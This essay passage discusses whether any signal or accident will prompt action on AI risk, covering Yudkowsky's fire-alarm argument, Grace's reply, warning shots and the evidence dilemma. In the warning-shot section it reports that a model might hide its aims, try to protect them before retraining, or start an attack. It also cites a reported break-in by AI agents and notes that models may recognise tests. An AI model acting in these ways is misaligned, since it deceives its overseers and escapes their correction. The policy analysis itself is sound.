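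In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017), an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that any event will produce agreement to act. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

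Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish more than wasting effort. Each tried to look calm while checking the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. It works by creating *common knowledge*. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no fire alarm, meaning no signal before it arrives that everyone accepts as a reason to act. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. People outside the leading project know less than its members. Sceptics can also explain away each new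 achievement as a sign that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so Yudkowsky expects the evidence always to be open to dispute.

Some recent evidence supports him. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so widely with the treatment of cheating that people with opposing views could each have found one to support them. But his argument is about a vague and sweeping event. There may be less to dispute about a narrower capability, such as breaking an encryption scheme, because an attack either works or doesn't. In December 2026, agencies in two countries accepted that the weaknesses were real and told people to prepare, though most of those people never saw the proof. It will be harder to agree on whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, or whether it is hiding its aims.

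Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote the main reply to Yudkowsky. She thinks he is wrong about fire alarms in buildings as well as in AI. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing too. She argues that societies usually respond to danger without any such signal. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment. Fear of looking silly slows this response but doesn't prevent it.

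Events since 2017 fit Grace's account better than the picture of a room full of people waiting in smoke. Governments have set up testing institutes and passed reporting laws without any single moment when everyone agreed. The process may still be too slow, and Grace herself says it doesn't look obviously up to the challenge. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of her essay, *Beyond Fire Alarms*, agrees that such alarms are rare but argues that their rarity is the problem. They take considerable resources to set up, and where nobody has set one up, nothing creates common knowledge.

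If so, it makes sense to build an alarm. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms largely because they have practised since childhood, and that with AI, people might need similar practice more than a clearer signal. Grace notes that a cautious person can also point to an alarm when others ask why they left. An official who wants to delay a popular model could point to a published test with a fixed threshold in the same way. If others had accepted the threshold beforehand, the official wouldn't have to convince all of them that the model was dangerous.

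### Would an accident be more persuasive?

Many people expect that if test results fail to prompt action, a *warning shot* will. This is a visible accident whose limited harm frightens people into preventing something worse. Unlike radar, it gives its first victims no notice.

Early writers on AI safety often assumed there would be no such accident, since a dangerous system would hide its aims until it could win. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* gives several reasons why that now looks less certain. Developers replace their models often, so a model might make a clumsy attempt to protect its aims before retraining changes them. Models are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one might begin an attack that it can't finish. The post claims only that warning shots are likely enough to justify deciding now how to respond.

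A later comment under the post names the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of what the post describes. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action. Two months later, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. The break-in may have helped bring about the accord, but the administration was already working on AI testing before the break-in.

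*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists the conditions an accident would have to meet to change policy. It would have to come early and suddenly enough, and shock people who had not expected it. They would have to blame AI and turn against further development, and someone would need to have a policy ready. The paper applies these conditions to several possible disasters and finds it quite plausible that no accident will meet them all.

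A pandemic would be shocking, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to prove that AI had helped create a virus. People might also want more AI to help them fight the pandemic. Past cyberattacks suggest that public alarm would be a poor guide to what an AI system can do, because it followed the inconvenience they caused rather than the attackers' skill. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched its controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. In 2015 a more sophisticated attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

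The analysis calls for a halt to work on more powerful AI systems, so it judges success by whether people restrain AI development and counts a turn towards better defences as a weakness in the response. But someone who mainly fears criminals with hacking tools would consider a cyberattack a very effective warning shot if it led every water company to repair its systems.

Historical examples give mixed evidence on whether disasters lead to restrictions. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* observes that after COVID-19 killed millions, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued in much of the world, even though nobody had ruled out a laboratory leak. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 post, rejects the inference from COVID-19 to AI and expects a major disaster caused by an AI laboratory to bring real restrictions. One important difference is that nobody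 could prove who was responsible for the pandemic, whereas people would know whom to blame for a disaster they could trace to a company.

A smaller shock did prompt a useful response in 1988, when a graduate student accidentally released the Morris worm, a program that stopped about a tenth of the early internet within a day. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, no agency had been watching for such a thing, and the worm led to the first computer emergency response team. The team cost little and threatened nobody's business. The attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted a much larger response, but part of it was directed at Iraq, whose government had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to remove that government. After a shock, governments act on whichever plan is ready, which may be the wrong one.

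*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* objects to relying on accidents. It calls it awful to hope for a disaster one is trying to prevent, and adds that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone". The British government paid for radar without waiting for bombs to fall on London. It acted on evidence that Germany was rearming, which was also open to argument at the time.

### How much evidence is enough?

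Whether the sign is a test result or an accident, someone has to decide when to stop gathering evidence and act. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective measures that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. That July, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

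Reviews of the evidence have the same delay. The 2026 safety report came out in February and covers work published before December 2025. It says AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, a roughly comparable figure from METR was an hour and a half.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), suggests that early-warning systems may ease the dilemma, and describes two kinds of rule. One requires specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears. The other requires the developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. When the evidence is missing or unclear, the release goes ahead under the first kind of rule and waits under the second.

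In the cost model, the first kind is the triggered policy, which makes sense while warning seldom fails. If models become better at recognising tests, *m* rises and the case for demanding proof of safety gets stronger. Several developers moved partway in that direction in 2025. When their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, they released the models with additional safeguards instead of waiting for certainty either way.

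A demand for more evidence can also be a way to avoid action. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare today's calls for "evidence-based" AI rules with arguments about tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when similar language helped delay regulation and protect the industries. The comparison doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling, since the harm from smoking was much better established in 1965 than most feared harms from AI are now.

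Casper and colleagues propose that regulation should first aim to produce information about the risks. They list 15 goals for rules that would help people identify, study and debate those risks. Such rules would be far less burdensome than restricting every model, and they would reduce the chance of a missed warning. Missed warnings account for most of the loss in the example above. Casper and colleagues find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States have substantial room to adopt more of these rules.
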